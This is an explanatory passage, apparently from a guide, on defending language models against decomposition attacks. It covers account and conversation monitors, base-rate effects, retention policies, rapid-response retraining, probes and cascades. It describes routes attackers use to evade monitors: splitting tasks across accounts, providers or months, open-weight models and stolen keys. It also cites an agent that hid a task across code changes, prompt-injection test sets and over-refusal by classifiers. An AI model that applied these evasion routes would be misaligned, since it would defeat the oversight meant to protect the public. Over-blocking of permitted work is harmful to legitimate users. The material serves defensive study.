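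The attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the results, and the novices whom safeguard classifiers are mainly meant to stop may not know how to do either. This limited attackers more in 2023, when Glukhov and colleagues described it, than it does now. In DecompBench, a language model divided the tasks. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an open model with 14 billion parameters both divided the tasks and combined the results.

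Combining answers is probably the harder half for a novice, who can't recognise a wrong one. Errors were common in DecompBench even though the agents could inspect the results of earlier steps. In the runs where GPT-5-mini failed through its own mistakes, 57% of the first errors came in the last third of the sequence.

More capable models give attackers more useful answers to harmless questions. Liao and colleagues varied only the model that answered these questions in their pipeline, and compared the combined results for 600 harmful goals. Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models tended to contribute more. Differences between families depended on refusals as well as size. DeepSeek's model refused 11% of the questions outright and was less useful to the attacker. GPT-5.2 partly refused 19% but still compared well with the others, because a partial refusal can leave enough for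 the attacker to use.

They also offer a theorem to explain the effect of scale. Let *R* be the probability that the combined answers from a real model are harmful, and *R*\* the same probability for an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly. If Δ is the real model's average excess loss per answer (how much worse it predicts answers than the ideal model does), then for *k* questions

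$$|R-R^*|\le\sqrt{k\Delta/2}$$

As models improve, Δ shrinks and *R* has to move closer to *R*\*. This doesn't mean the risk must rise, since *R*\* could be low. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so with six questions the theorem's bound is informative only if Δ is below one third. For a 300-token answer, that is an excess loss of about 0.001 per token. Real models are probably further from ideal than that, so the theorem may have little practical use, and the experiment is better evidence.

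Finally, harmless parts are often available elsewhere. Honest people ask about them too, so textbooks, search engines and other models may supply them. Jones and colleagues similarly note that an attacker who could do the work alone gains nothing from combining models. A tester should therefore measure how far an attacker gets without the guarded model and count only the difference, as the leakage measure does through *p*₀.

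DecompBench does this only in part, because it gave the weak Llama model only the whole tasks, not the split ones. But two of the seven agents, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3-Coder, have openly available weights, so an attacker can run them without a classifier. GLM-5.3 completed 53% of the split tasks, compared with 68% for the best closed models. If a defence had stopped every split task on the closed models, an attacker who switched to GLM-5.3 would still have completed more than half of them.

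## Monitoring conversations and accounts over time

A system has to evaluate the parts of a divided task together to catch it. A monitor scores a series of messages, which may be one long conversation or everything an account has sent in a month. An exchange classifier does some of this, but only within one conversation.

### What a monitor needs

The customer who wants the bakery's biscuit recipe might ask about sugar on Monday, fat on Wednesday and weight on Friday, each time in a new conversation. A monitor that receives one conversation at a time has no more information than an ordinary classifier. To detect the pattern, the bakery first has to link the three conversations, usually through her account.

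The monitor also has to run often enough to catch an attack before it succeeds. Running it every Sunday takes little compute, but by then the attacker already has the recipe from Friday's answer. Running it after every message could stop that answer, though it takes more compute and creates more chances for a false alarm.

A busy account soon produces more text than a model can process at once, so the monitor has to leave something out. It might keep the latest messages, the most suspicious ones, or only a running score. Adding more history doesn't always help, because harmless text dilutes a weak signal, as it does in long inputs. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues (2026) in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several code changes. Monitors that just received more history missed the task, and only one that tracked how suspicion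 built up caught it.

Finally, a monitor can judge words or actions. In a chat there is little difference, because the model acts only by answering. The difference matters with an agent, since "Tidy up the recipe folder" sounds innocent but emailing the folder to a rival bakery does not.

### Keeping a user's most suspicious queries

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) compared detectors that judge single prompts with detectors that judge users. They wrote 50 biology questions that safety-trained models refused and weak models got wrong, then had a small model split them into parts. For harmless examples, they split questions from WMDP, a public test on hazardous subjects whose questions leading models almost never refuse. The two sets cover similar subjects, so telling them apart is harder than telling an attack from ordinary traffic.

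The table gives the AUC (how often a harmful case outscores a harmless one), which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Detector | What it receives | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | One prompt | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on these attacks | One prompt | 0.76 |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned on these attacks | The user's most suspicious prompts | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 70B | One prompt | 0.71 |
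| Llama 3 70B | The user's most suspicious prompts | 0.86 |

Fine-tuning helped even on single prompts, which shouldn't happen if honest users send identical ones. But some of the paper's example parts are openly suspicious. The detector may also have learned a shortcut, because GPT-4.1 rewrote the refused questions but not the others.

Prompt history helped the larger model, Llama 3 70B, much more than it helped the fine-tuned guard. Llama 3 70B did worse than the guard on single prompts but better on a set of them, perhaps because finding a pattern across 30 prompts takes more general ability than scoring one.

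The simplest memory is a rolling window of the user's latest queries, fewer than 100 in this study. It worked well when about half the queries were harmful, but an attacker can push harmful queries out of the window by asking many innocent ones in between. Brown and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned guard score every query in histories of up to 400 and kept the 30 with the highest scores. A second model then judged those 30 together.

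Suppose 8 of a user's 400 queries are harmful and evenly spread. The latest 100 queries would contain about two of them, while a buffer of the 30 most suspicious queries would contain all eight if the scores were perfect. But the scores are imperfect, and with an AUC of 0.76, on average 24% of the 392 harmless queries, or about 94, score higher than a given harmful one. Many of the eight would therefore never reach the buffer. Brown and colleagues found that dilution could still raise false positives considerably for every classifier they tried.

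Each simulated user was a set of prompts drawn at random from pools, so the test probably measured whether an account contained many suspicious prompts more than whether those prompts formed parts of one task.

### Monitors that judge a conversation as it grows

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) studies monitors that judge the conversation so far each time a message arrives. Its dataset, DecomposedHarm, contains harmful tasks for AI agents, split into parts that seem harmless and then checked by people. The agent portion has 582 harmful sequences, typically of seven requests, and 583 harmless ones. Mixing in random harmless requests made the attacks harder to recognise.

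Their scoring gave a monitor credit for any flag up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable. A monitor that flagged a harmful sequence at the opening greeting would get full credit, and flagging this early would lower its score only through false alarms on harmless sequences.

The Oxford benchmark that cites Hills was also meant to measure timing. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, played the agent and simulated its tools, which turned the sequences into full transcripts. The benchmark also has 582 versions with harmless requests mixed in and 1,644 in which the agent refuses partway through. Another 2,828 transcripts contain prompt injection, in which an instruction meant to redirect the agent is hidden in something it reads, such as an email. There are about 6,200 transcripts in all.

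They ran 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were general models with different prompts, including nine prompts from Chen, Joshi and colleagues, and the other three used ready-made guards. The table shows five of the prompted monitors, all running on Gemma 4. The columns for attacks caught and flags on time each use the best threshold that flags no more than 10% of harmless transcripts.

| What the monitor receives | What it judges | AUC, divided tasks | Divided tasks caught | First flag on time | AUC, prompt injection |
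|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The action | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| Everything so far | The intent of the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| Everything so far | The latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Quotes another model picks from everything so far | The quotes | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |
| User and tool messages so far (a prompt from Chen, Joshi and colleagues) | The chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94% | 14% | 0.511 |

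A monitor that judged each action alone missed 22% of the divided tasks, and one that also had the history missed 6%. The monitor without history still had an AUC of 0.904, which is surprisingly high for tasks made of harmless parts. In many of these transcripts, at least one of the agent's actions must have looked harmful by itself, so the benchmark is easier than one where every action looks harmless.

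The two monitors that judged words did no better than guessing on prompt injection, largely because of how the researchers built the comparison. Harmful and harmless transcripts contain the same hidden instruction and differ only in whether the agent obeys it, so a monitor that reacts to the instruction will flag both. Judging the agent's action instead scores almost as well on divided tasks (0.952 against 0.960) and works on both kinds of attack, which is a good reason to prefer it for agents.

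### Locating the moment of harm

The "on time" column depends on what the Oxford researchers call the harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to doing something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. In one of their transcripts, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A first flag from message 25 to message 68 counts as on time. A flag at message 1 is too early, and one at message 71 is too late because nobody can get the data back.

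On divided tasks, even the best monitor raised its first flag inside the window only half the time. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers chose each threshold on the same transcripts they used for scoring. Choosing thresholds on separate transcripts lowered the figure by about 12 percentage points on average.

Almost all the badly timed flags were early. The researchers inspected 21 of them and found that many fell on preparatory steps and only one came before any harmful content. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as on time added 14 to 27 points. The start of the window is uncertain because a language model chose it. When two models labelled 40 transcripts, they picked exactly the same message in 67.5% of them.

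Whether an early flag is a mistake depends on what the company does with it. If the company stops the agent, an early flag prevents more harm than a late one. If the company sends the transcript to a human reviewer, the reviewer may find only preparations that an honest user could also have made, and clear the account.

Refusals cause a similar problem. When an agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have done harm, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the transcripts on most models. The Oxford researchers count these flags as false positives because no harm followed, but a refused attempt may be the evidence an account reviewer needs about what the user wants.

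### Why most flagged accounts are innocent

Attackers are rare, which affects a monitor's usefulness more than its AUC does. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and one in 100,000 is malicious. A monitor detects 80% of malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 100 | 80 |
| Innocent | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only 80 of about 10,080 flagged accounts are malicious, or 0.8%. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

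$$P(\text{malicious}\mid\text{flagged})=\frac{dp}{dp+f(1-p)}$$

Raising detection to 100% would increase the share of flagged accounts that are malicious to only about 1%. For half of the flagged accounts to be malicious, the developers would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.0008%.

The example also assumes a strong monitor. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.95 catches about 85% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%, but only 22% at 0.1%. Catching 80% at 0.1% would require an AUC of about 0.997. Real scores won't follow the curves exactly, but a high AUC on a benchmark where half the cases are attacks is weak evidence of good performance at the thresholds a large service needs.

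The false-positive rate in this calculation is also per account. A rate of 0.1% per conversation would be much worse, because false alarms add up over a user's conversations as they do over the chunks of a long input. An honest user with 100 conversations would have nearly a 10% chance of being flagged.

Someone therefore has to review the evidence before banning a flagged account, since banning on flags alone would remove about 125 innocent users for every attacker. At 15 minutes per account, reviewing 10,080 accounts would take 2,520 hours, more than a year of one person's work. The reviewers would also have to be extremely accurate. If they mistook just 1% of the innocent users for attackers, they would ban 100 of them, more than the 80 attackers they could catch. Such errors are likely when attackers divide up their tasks, because their questions may look much like a chemist's ordinary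 ones.

A second automated check can reduce the number of flagged accounts that people must review. If it keeps 90% of the malicious accounts and clears 99% of the innocent ones, 72 malicious and 100 innocent accounts remain, which is a manageable number to review. This works only if the second check makes different mistakes from the first, because two monitors that both react to chemistry vocabulary, for example, will flag the same innocent chemists.

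Another option is to monitor a group in which attackers are more common. If one account in 1,000 were malicious, about 44% of the original monitor's flags would be correct. A company could also respond to a first flag with something milder than a ban, such as asking the user to verify their identity or explain the work.

Companies sometimes ban accounts by mistake. Anthropic's transparency figures for July to December 2025 list about 52,000 appeals against account bans, of which 1,700, or roughly 3%, succeeded. This isn't an error rate for monitors, because the bans cover every kind of violation and some wrongly banned users won't have appealed.

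### How a divided task escapes account monitoring

All this assumes that the monitor receives the whole task. If an attacker spreads six questions over six accounts, each account contains only one harmless question, and the monitor does no better than a classifier. Brown and colleagues reply that this approach carries obstacles and risks for the attacker. Each account may need its own payment method, identity checks like those at banks would make new accounts harder to open, and switching between accounts can itself leave unusual patterns. These difficulties will probably stop casual attackers more often than state-sponsored ones.

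An attacker can also take over an account with an innocent history. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. Monitoring over time has an advantage here, because the account's behaviour may suddenly change.

Attackers who split their questions among several providers are harder to counter, because no provider sees all of the questions. Companies could pool their records, but they would be sharing private conversations with competitors. Open-weight models make the problem worse, because an attacker can run them without anyone keeping a log. Brown and colleagues noted in 2025 that these models had historically trailed proprietary ones by at least six months. An attacker may therefore still need a monitored service for the hardest parts, but a few hard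 requests leave much less evidence than a whole project.

Spacing out questions also helps an attacker. A monitor that deletes everything after 30 days can't connect questions asked two months apart, and Anthropic expects, according to its safeguards report, that a novice's weapons project would take weeks or months. The company could keep a suspicion score after deleting the text, but it could no longer check whether the score was right.

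Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, which require the provider to delete each request and answer after processing it. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but the provider has no earlier exchanges to compare it with, so it can miss a task divided across several requests.

### What companies do now

Anthropic tried to close that gap with its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since 9 June 2026. Under this policy, it keeps requests to its most capable models, and their answers, for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. The change affected organisations that had zero retention, since Anthropic was already keeping consumers' conversations. Anthropic's stated reasons include espionage and extortion campaigns that show up only across many requests, and attackers who send hundreds of variations of one prompt until one works.

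By default, no employee can read the retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open them in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and every access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

Anthropic expected the retention rule to be unpopular, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests" in a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). According to ai.rud.is (2026), a blog that analysed the risk report, Anthropic had seen attackers use compromised accounts or keys against the customers who owned them, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking beyond single requests.

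On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed an alternative called Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps control of the text. OpenAI was testing it with early customers and planned to begin a wider release in September.

Anthropic then changed course on 1 September, when its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system, designed with more than 100 customers. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that the system entered public beta in late November.

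| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | In the customer's own cloud account | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys |
| What checks it | Automated systems, then approved Anthropic reviewers | Automated systems | Automated systems |
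| Who investigates a flag | Anthropic | The customer | The customer |
| What the AI company's staff can learn from a flag | The conversation | Not the conversation | The type and severity of the activity |

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards checks a rolling window of a customer's traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, stolen credentials, or agents exceeding their instructions. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it sends the customer's security team a record that contains no prompts or answers, and the team investigates using its own logs. Anthropic calls this record a Safety Case, but it is unrelated to a developer's safety case for a model. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud company runs the whole process. Pogorelec reports that support for Microsoft's platform is still to come.

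This arrangement works well when a company's key has been stolen or its agent has gone wrong, because the customer wants to know and is best placed to check. It works much less well when the customer is malicious, because the warning goes to the people it is about. Limiting the system to eligible organisations reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it. OpenAI's design handles malicious customers better because OpenAI also receives a signal, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

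Neither company's announcement gives a detection rate or a false-positive rate. Customers will learn the false-positive rate themselves, since their own staff now do the reviewing. From September until the new safeguards were ready, eligible customers received zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1, so Anthropic had to rely on checking their requests one at a time.

### The privacy objection

People tell AI models about their illnesses, legal disputes and unreleased products. Monitoring over time requires companies to keep that material, which can then be stolen, demanded by a court or later put to new uses. If more than 99% of flagged accounts are innocent, nearly all the private conversations that reviewers open belong to people who did nothing wrong. The Oxford researchers describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users.

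One reply is to keep less data and restrict access to it, as Anthropic's 30-day rule does. Many businesses found this insufficient. Banks, law firms and health companies often work under rules about who may see certain information, and even a careful reviewer at Anthropic is an outsider. According to Help Net Security, customers objected to who would do the reviewing, not to review itself.

Customer-held storage answers that objection fairly well, but it changes what "zero data retention" means. The customer keeps the conversations instead of the AI company, so a customer that used to delete its logs now has to store and protect them. The change also doesn't help employees who would rather not have a manager investigate their questions.

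Both companies also rely on automated analysis and promise that their staff won't read the text. This protects customers, but less than deletion would, because the software still has to process readable text to find a pattern. Customers must trust that it sends out only what the company says it does. Keeping the text from staff also makes mistakes harder to correct. Under OpenAI's system, staff can see that an account triggered a severe cyber warning but not the conversation that caused it, so a customer who wants to appeal may have to hand over the material that the system was meant to keep private.

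The strongest argument for monitoring is that the alternative also harms honest users. Without a record of past activity, a company that wants to stop people from splitting a harmful task into innocuous requests has to block those requests, and most people who send them are honest users such as chemists, security engineers and parents of diabetic children. A monitor lets the company answer them and step in only when a pattern appears. The benefit depends on false alarms being rare and having mild consequences, and is lost if a flag leads straight to a ban.

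Individual users get the least benefit from the new designs. Axios reports that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is for organisations. A freelance chemist with a personal subscription may be just as likely to trigger a false alarm as a chemist at a large company, but the freelancer has no security team to investigate it and no control over where their conversations are stored.

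## Choosing a repair and counting its cost

The repair depends on why the attack escaped. New training examples close a coverage gap. An ability gap needs a stronger classifier or one that uses the guarded model's internal states, and a context gap needs a classifier that receives more of the conversation. When every message is harmless by itself, the company needs a history of the user's requests or limits on who can use the model.

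The wrong repair takes as much work as the right one and fixes very little, as when the bakery added "yellow powder" examples to close a context gap.

### Rapid response to a new attack

A coverage gap usually takes the least work to repair, because the developer can keep the same classifier and retrain it. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed relying on the speed of this repair in *Rapid Response*. The developer watches for new attacks and blocks the whole class after seeing a few examples, instead of trying to build a classifier that resists every attack.

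A handful of examples is not enough to train on, so a language model first writes many variants of each observed attack, giving them other harmful goals. Peng and colleagues requested 1,000 variants for each of six attack strategies. They then fine-tuned an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, on the variants and on harmless prompts from WildChat.

With one observed example per strategy, the retrained classifier cut successful attacks by 99.6%, averaged over three guarded models. It cut them by 93.6% when the same strategies were altered in ways it had not trained on. The share of original successes that remained was about 16 times as high for the altered versions (6.4%) as for the familiar ones (0.4%). Text-matching rules written by a model also worked well on the familiar attacks, but their effectiveness fell much more than the classifier's on the altered ones.

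The generated variants accounted for much of the gain. When the researchers trained the classifier on repeated copies of the observed attacks, 12% of attacks across the familiar and altered sets still succeeded. When they trained it on the full number of variants, about 1.3% did. A more capable generator also helped this classifier, though less consistently.

Refusals of harmless WildChat prompts barely rose. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this is partly because the classifier had trained on other WildChat prompts, so a service with different users might get more false alarms. The altered attacks were still versions of known strategies, so the experiment doesn't show how the classifier would handle a held-out attack family.

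With rapid response, some attacks will succeed before the classifier is patched. Peng and colleagues warn that this may be inadequate where a single answer can do great harm. Rapid response suits misuse that takes many exchanges, such as a novice's weapons project, because a patch could interrupt the work. But someone has to notice the attack first. The experiment assumed that the developer could recognise successful attacks afterwards, which is hard to guarantee for attacks that the classifier missed.

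Anthropic made a repair of this kind in mid-2026. It had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 for all users because of a US government directive over one potential jailbreak, though it disagreed that so narrow a finding justified a recall. The model returned around the start of July with a new classifier. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the classifier blocks the jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The 99% applies to one known technique, and Peng and colleagues' weaker results on altered attacks are a good reason to test variants separately.

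### A guard that updates itself

Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has automated most of this work since April 2026 with a system that maintains a small guard model of 1.7 billion parameters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* describes the system.

A round begins when staff confirm a new threat, which may be a new form of attack or a harmful subject missing from the training data. For a new form, several language models rewrite ordinary requests, both harmful and harmless, in that form. For a new subject, they write harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones. Each round produces about 4,000 examples.

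After checking the labels, the system runs the deployed guard eight times on each example. It keeps all the examples that the guard got wrong or was uncertain about, and only some of the easy ones. Leaving out the easy examples lowered the F1 score by about nine points out of 100 in the two rounds where the researchers tried it.

The system then trains a fresh guard on the data from every round so far. It deploys the new version if the F1 score is at least 95 on the new threat and has fallen by no more than 5 points on any earlier one. If the version fails either test, the system adds a corrective stage of training or generates new data. After two failures, a person takes over.

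In two months the system closed 14 of 15 new threats. Each took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, while the old manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The researchers report F1 scores for six of the threats, listed here in the order the system handled them.

| Threat | Before any update | After its own update | After the sixth update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 96.7 | 96.2 |
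| False claims about territorial sovereignty | 21.6 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| Misinformation that could cause physical harm | 61.0 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 98.6 | 98.2 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 98.4 | 97.9 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

The original guard wrongly flagged 67% of harmless role-play requests and the retrained one flagged under 2%, so the new guard wasn't simply blocking more. By the retraining test, these misses were coverage gaps, because a very small model could learn to catch the attacks once it had examples of them.

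Later updates did little damage to earlier repairs. The largest drop from a threat's first repaired score was 1.4 points, for classical Chinese after the fourth update, and most of that drop was later reversed. The score on one of six general safety benchmarks fell four points in a single round, then mostly recovered. Training each version on all the accumulated data probably explains this stability.

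The five-point rule compares each version only with the one before, so the score for a threat could fall four points in every round without breaking the rule and be 20 points lower after five rounds. That hasn't happened in the reported scores, but a developer who copies the rule should also compare each version with the best earlier one.

The threat that the system failed to close used a low-resource language. The models that write the examples are weak in such languages, so the training data was poor. The system handles only single requests and single exchanges, so its results are not evidence of how it would perform in long conversations. A person must still confirm each threat, a step the researchers keep on purpose because it makes the training data harder for an attacker to poison.

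Sharma and colleagues warn that training on low-quality generated attacks may make a classifier worse. They recommend checking that each attack gets a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, and that the "harmless" examples aren't so close to the forbidden subject that their labels become unreliable. A team rushing to patch a live system will be tempted to skip these checks.

### Linear probes

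More training examples alone won't help if the classifier isn't capable enough to recognize an attack. A larger classifier might, but running one on all traffic takes a lot of compute. A linear probe needs far less because it reuses the guarded model's computation.

At each token *t*, the probe of Cunningham and colleagues computes a score *z* and turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

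$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b,\qquad p_t=\sigma(z_t)$$

Here ψ is the list of numbers that the guarded model computed for that token across all its layers. *W* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant, and σ converts any score into a probability between 0 and 1, with a score of 0 becoming 0.5.

The researchers estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

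Cunningham and colleagues call their averaging of scores over the last *M* tokens logit smoothing (a logit is a score before σ converts it):

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

They averaged the scores of 16 tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other fifteen score −2, the average is about −1.4, which is still on the harmless side. In deployment they use a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because it requires storing only one number.

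The training loss weights the penalty at each token by a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive shares adding up to one:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=M}^{T}w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

The label *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, and *T* is the number of tokens. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and the researchers set it to 1. If the three smoothed scores in an answer are −4, 0 and 4, their weights are 0.03%, 1.8% and 98.2%, so a harmless opening with the lowest score barely affects training.

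Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red teaming. Smoothing and weighting each improved the probe, and combining them worked best. Using fewer layers made it worse. The full version caught more attacks than a very small separate classifier and almost as many as one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests, so using the probe to save compute may inconvenience scientists.

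A probe requires access to the guarded model's internal states, which a company that uses another company's model through an API usually doesn't have. It also works only with the model it was built for, so each new guarded model needs a new probe, while a separate classifier can guard several models.

### Why a probe and a separate classifier make different errors

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe and the separate classifiers on data from the same pipeline, but the probe made noticeably different errors. When the researchers ranked the red-teaming exchanges by score, the probe's ranking matched the Haiku classifier's less closely than the two separate classifiers' rankings matched each other.

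The probe and the separate classifier probably make different errors because they receive the same examples in different forms. A separate classifier has to interpret the text, while the probe receives numbers that reflect the guarded model's interpretation, which may include a decoded message. But the probe only computes a weighted sum of those numbers, so it can't make a fine distinction unless the guarded model's internal states already separate the two sides. Fine-tuning can change all of a separate classifier's weights, so it can learn distinctions that the guarded model never needed. The experiment shows that the errors differ, but it doesn't test this explanation directly.

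Anthropic adds that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate the model's internal states than its visible output.

Two classifiers catch more attacks together when they miss different ones. If each misses 10% of attacks, the share that gets past both is 10% when they miss the same attacks and 1% when their misses are independent. Real pairs fall somewhere between these two figures.

Anthropic's production system combines the two scores instead of treating each as a separate alarm:

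$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe's score is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the combined score is 1.2, on the harmful side. If the scores are 1 and −3, the combined score is −0.8, on the harmless side, and the classifier's score has corrected what may have been a false alarm from the probe.

In tests on the red-teaming exchanges, adding the probe to the Haiku classifier reduced misses much more than adding the very small classifier did. The researchers chose the weights using the same attacks they scored on, which slightly inflates the results for every combination. But weighting the probe and the Haiku classifier equally worked almost as well, so the choice of weights probably made little difference.

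### Two-stage cascades

Running a separate classifier on every exchange would throw away the savings from the probe. In a cascade, a cheap first stage scores everything and an expensive second stage scores only what the first stage flags. If the two stages cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per exchange, and the first passes on a share *r* of the traffic, the average cost is

$$C=c_1+r\,c_2$$

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, both stages were separate classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute per request as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit per request, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for most of that because it has to process every request.

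The production system therefore uses the probe as its first stage. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic, so average compute falls to about 0.055, the same eightfold saving the researchers report.

The first stage can raise many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check, not a refusal. Its misses are more serious because an attack scored as harmless never reaches the second stage. In the pipeline Majhi and colleagues tested, 72% of attacks from new collections got through this way. Cunningham and colleagues set the first-stage threshold in their earlier cascade so that it flagged the vast majority of examples from their internal red teaming. A new attack may not resemble those examples, so testers should measure the first stage separately on held-out attacks.

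### Refusals and compute

Anthropic reports that its first prototype classifier refused about 44% of traffic. Between the first and second generations of its classifiers, refusals on production traffic fell from 0.38% to 0.05%, and the added compute fell from 23.7% to about 1%. The improvement is large, but these figures don't all measure the same thing.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including their own rebuilt version of the older pair of classifiers.

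| System | Compute (older pair = 100) | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rebuilt pair refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of the fall from 0.38% can't be due to the exchange design, the cascade or the probe. Different thresholds and training probably account for much of it. The production system refuses slightly more traffic than the cascade before it, so the probe's benefits were less compute and better robustness, not fewer refusals.

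Another difference makes the improvement look too small, because the 0.38% comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. When Sharma and colleagues used the same method with the broader constitution from their bug bounty, the refusal rate was about 1.74%. The newer system covers chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons, and its refusal rate is only 0.05%.

The two headline refusal figures also measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase over the unguarded model on 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals. The 0.05% is the share of queries the new system flagged during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

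The compute figures have several baselines:

| Figure | Baseline |
|---|---|
| 23.7% extra | The cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers |
| About 1% extra | The cost of running Claude Opus 4 without classifiers |
| 3.5% of the cost | The rebuilt pair of older classifiers |
| 40 times cheaper | The single exchange classifier |
| 100 times cheaper | The Haiku 4.5 classifier on every exchange in a test set of attacks |

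The first two figures are not directly comparable because Opus 4 is more expensive than 3.5 Sonnet, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to its cost. A developer who guards a small, cheap model should expect the percentage to be higher than 1%.

Some of the savings came from newer underlying models and more efficient software, not from the cascade or the probe. Cunningham and colleagues report that, before they added a first stage, these changes had already made the second-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the exchange classifier.

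### What happens after a flag

How much a false alarm harms users depends on what the system does next. Blocking the answer is the simplest response, but it leaves an honest user without an answer.

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, usually sends flagged requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that this applies to certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training one model on another's answers). Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers conservatively and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above because it covers more subjects and counts sessions instead of single queries.

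The bakery could do the same by sending flagged questions to an older assistant that has never had the secret recipe. A customer with an innocent question about gingerbread would still get an answer, and a thief would learn nothing secret. With routing, an attacker whose request is flagged can get only what the weaker model can provide. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 with its classifiers performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. But an attack that escapes the classifier still reaches the stronger model.

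A false alarm harms the user less under routing, so a developer can start with a broad classifier. Anthropic says that a very broad biology classifier let it release Fable 5 while it worked on a more precise one. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut biology blocks by about 85% in August, though the model still wouldn't help with work that has both peaceful and harmful uses, such as virology and toxicology.

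Routing makes it harder to know which model answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate the model because it refused some test prompts or sent them to Opus 4.8. On ProgramBench, the fallback rate was 100%.

Telling users about the switch helps, and Anthropic does this for requests it routes to Opus 4.8. But it originally hid its restrictions on using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that the company made these safeguards visible after complaints and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". A hidden restriction may slow an attacker who would otherwise reword a request until it worked, but it also gives honest users worse answers without telling them why.

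### Security workers and verified access

Security workers have a particular reason to complain when safeguards block legitimate work, because they ask for the same technical details about malware and working exploits that attackers want. In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the title phrase for the time defenders lose to these blocks.

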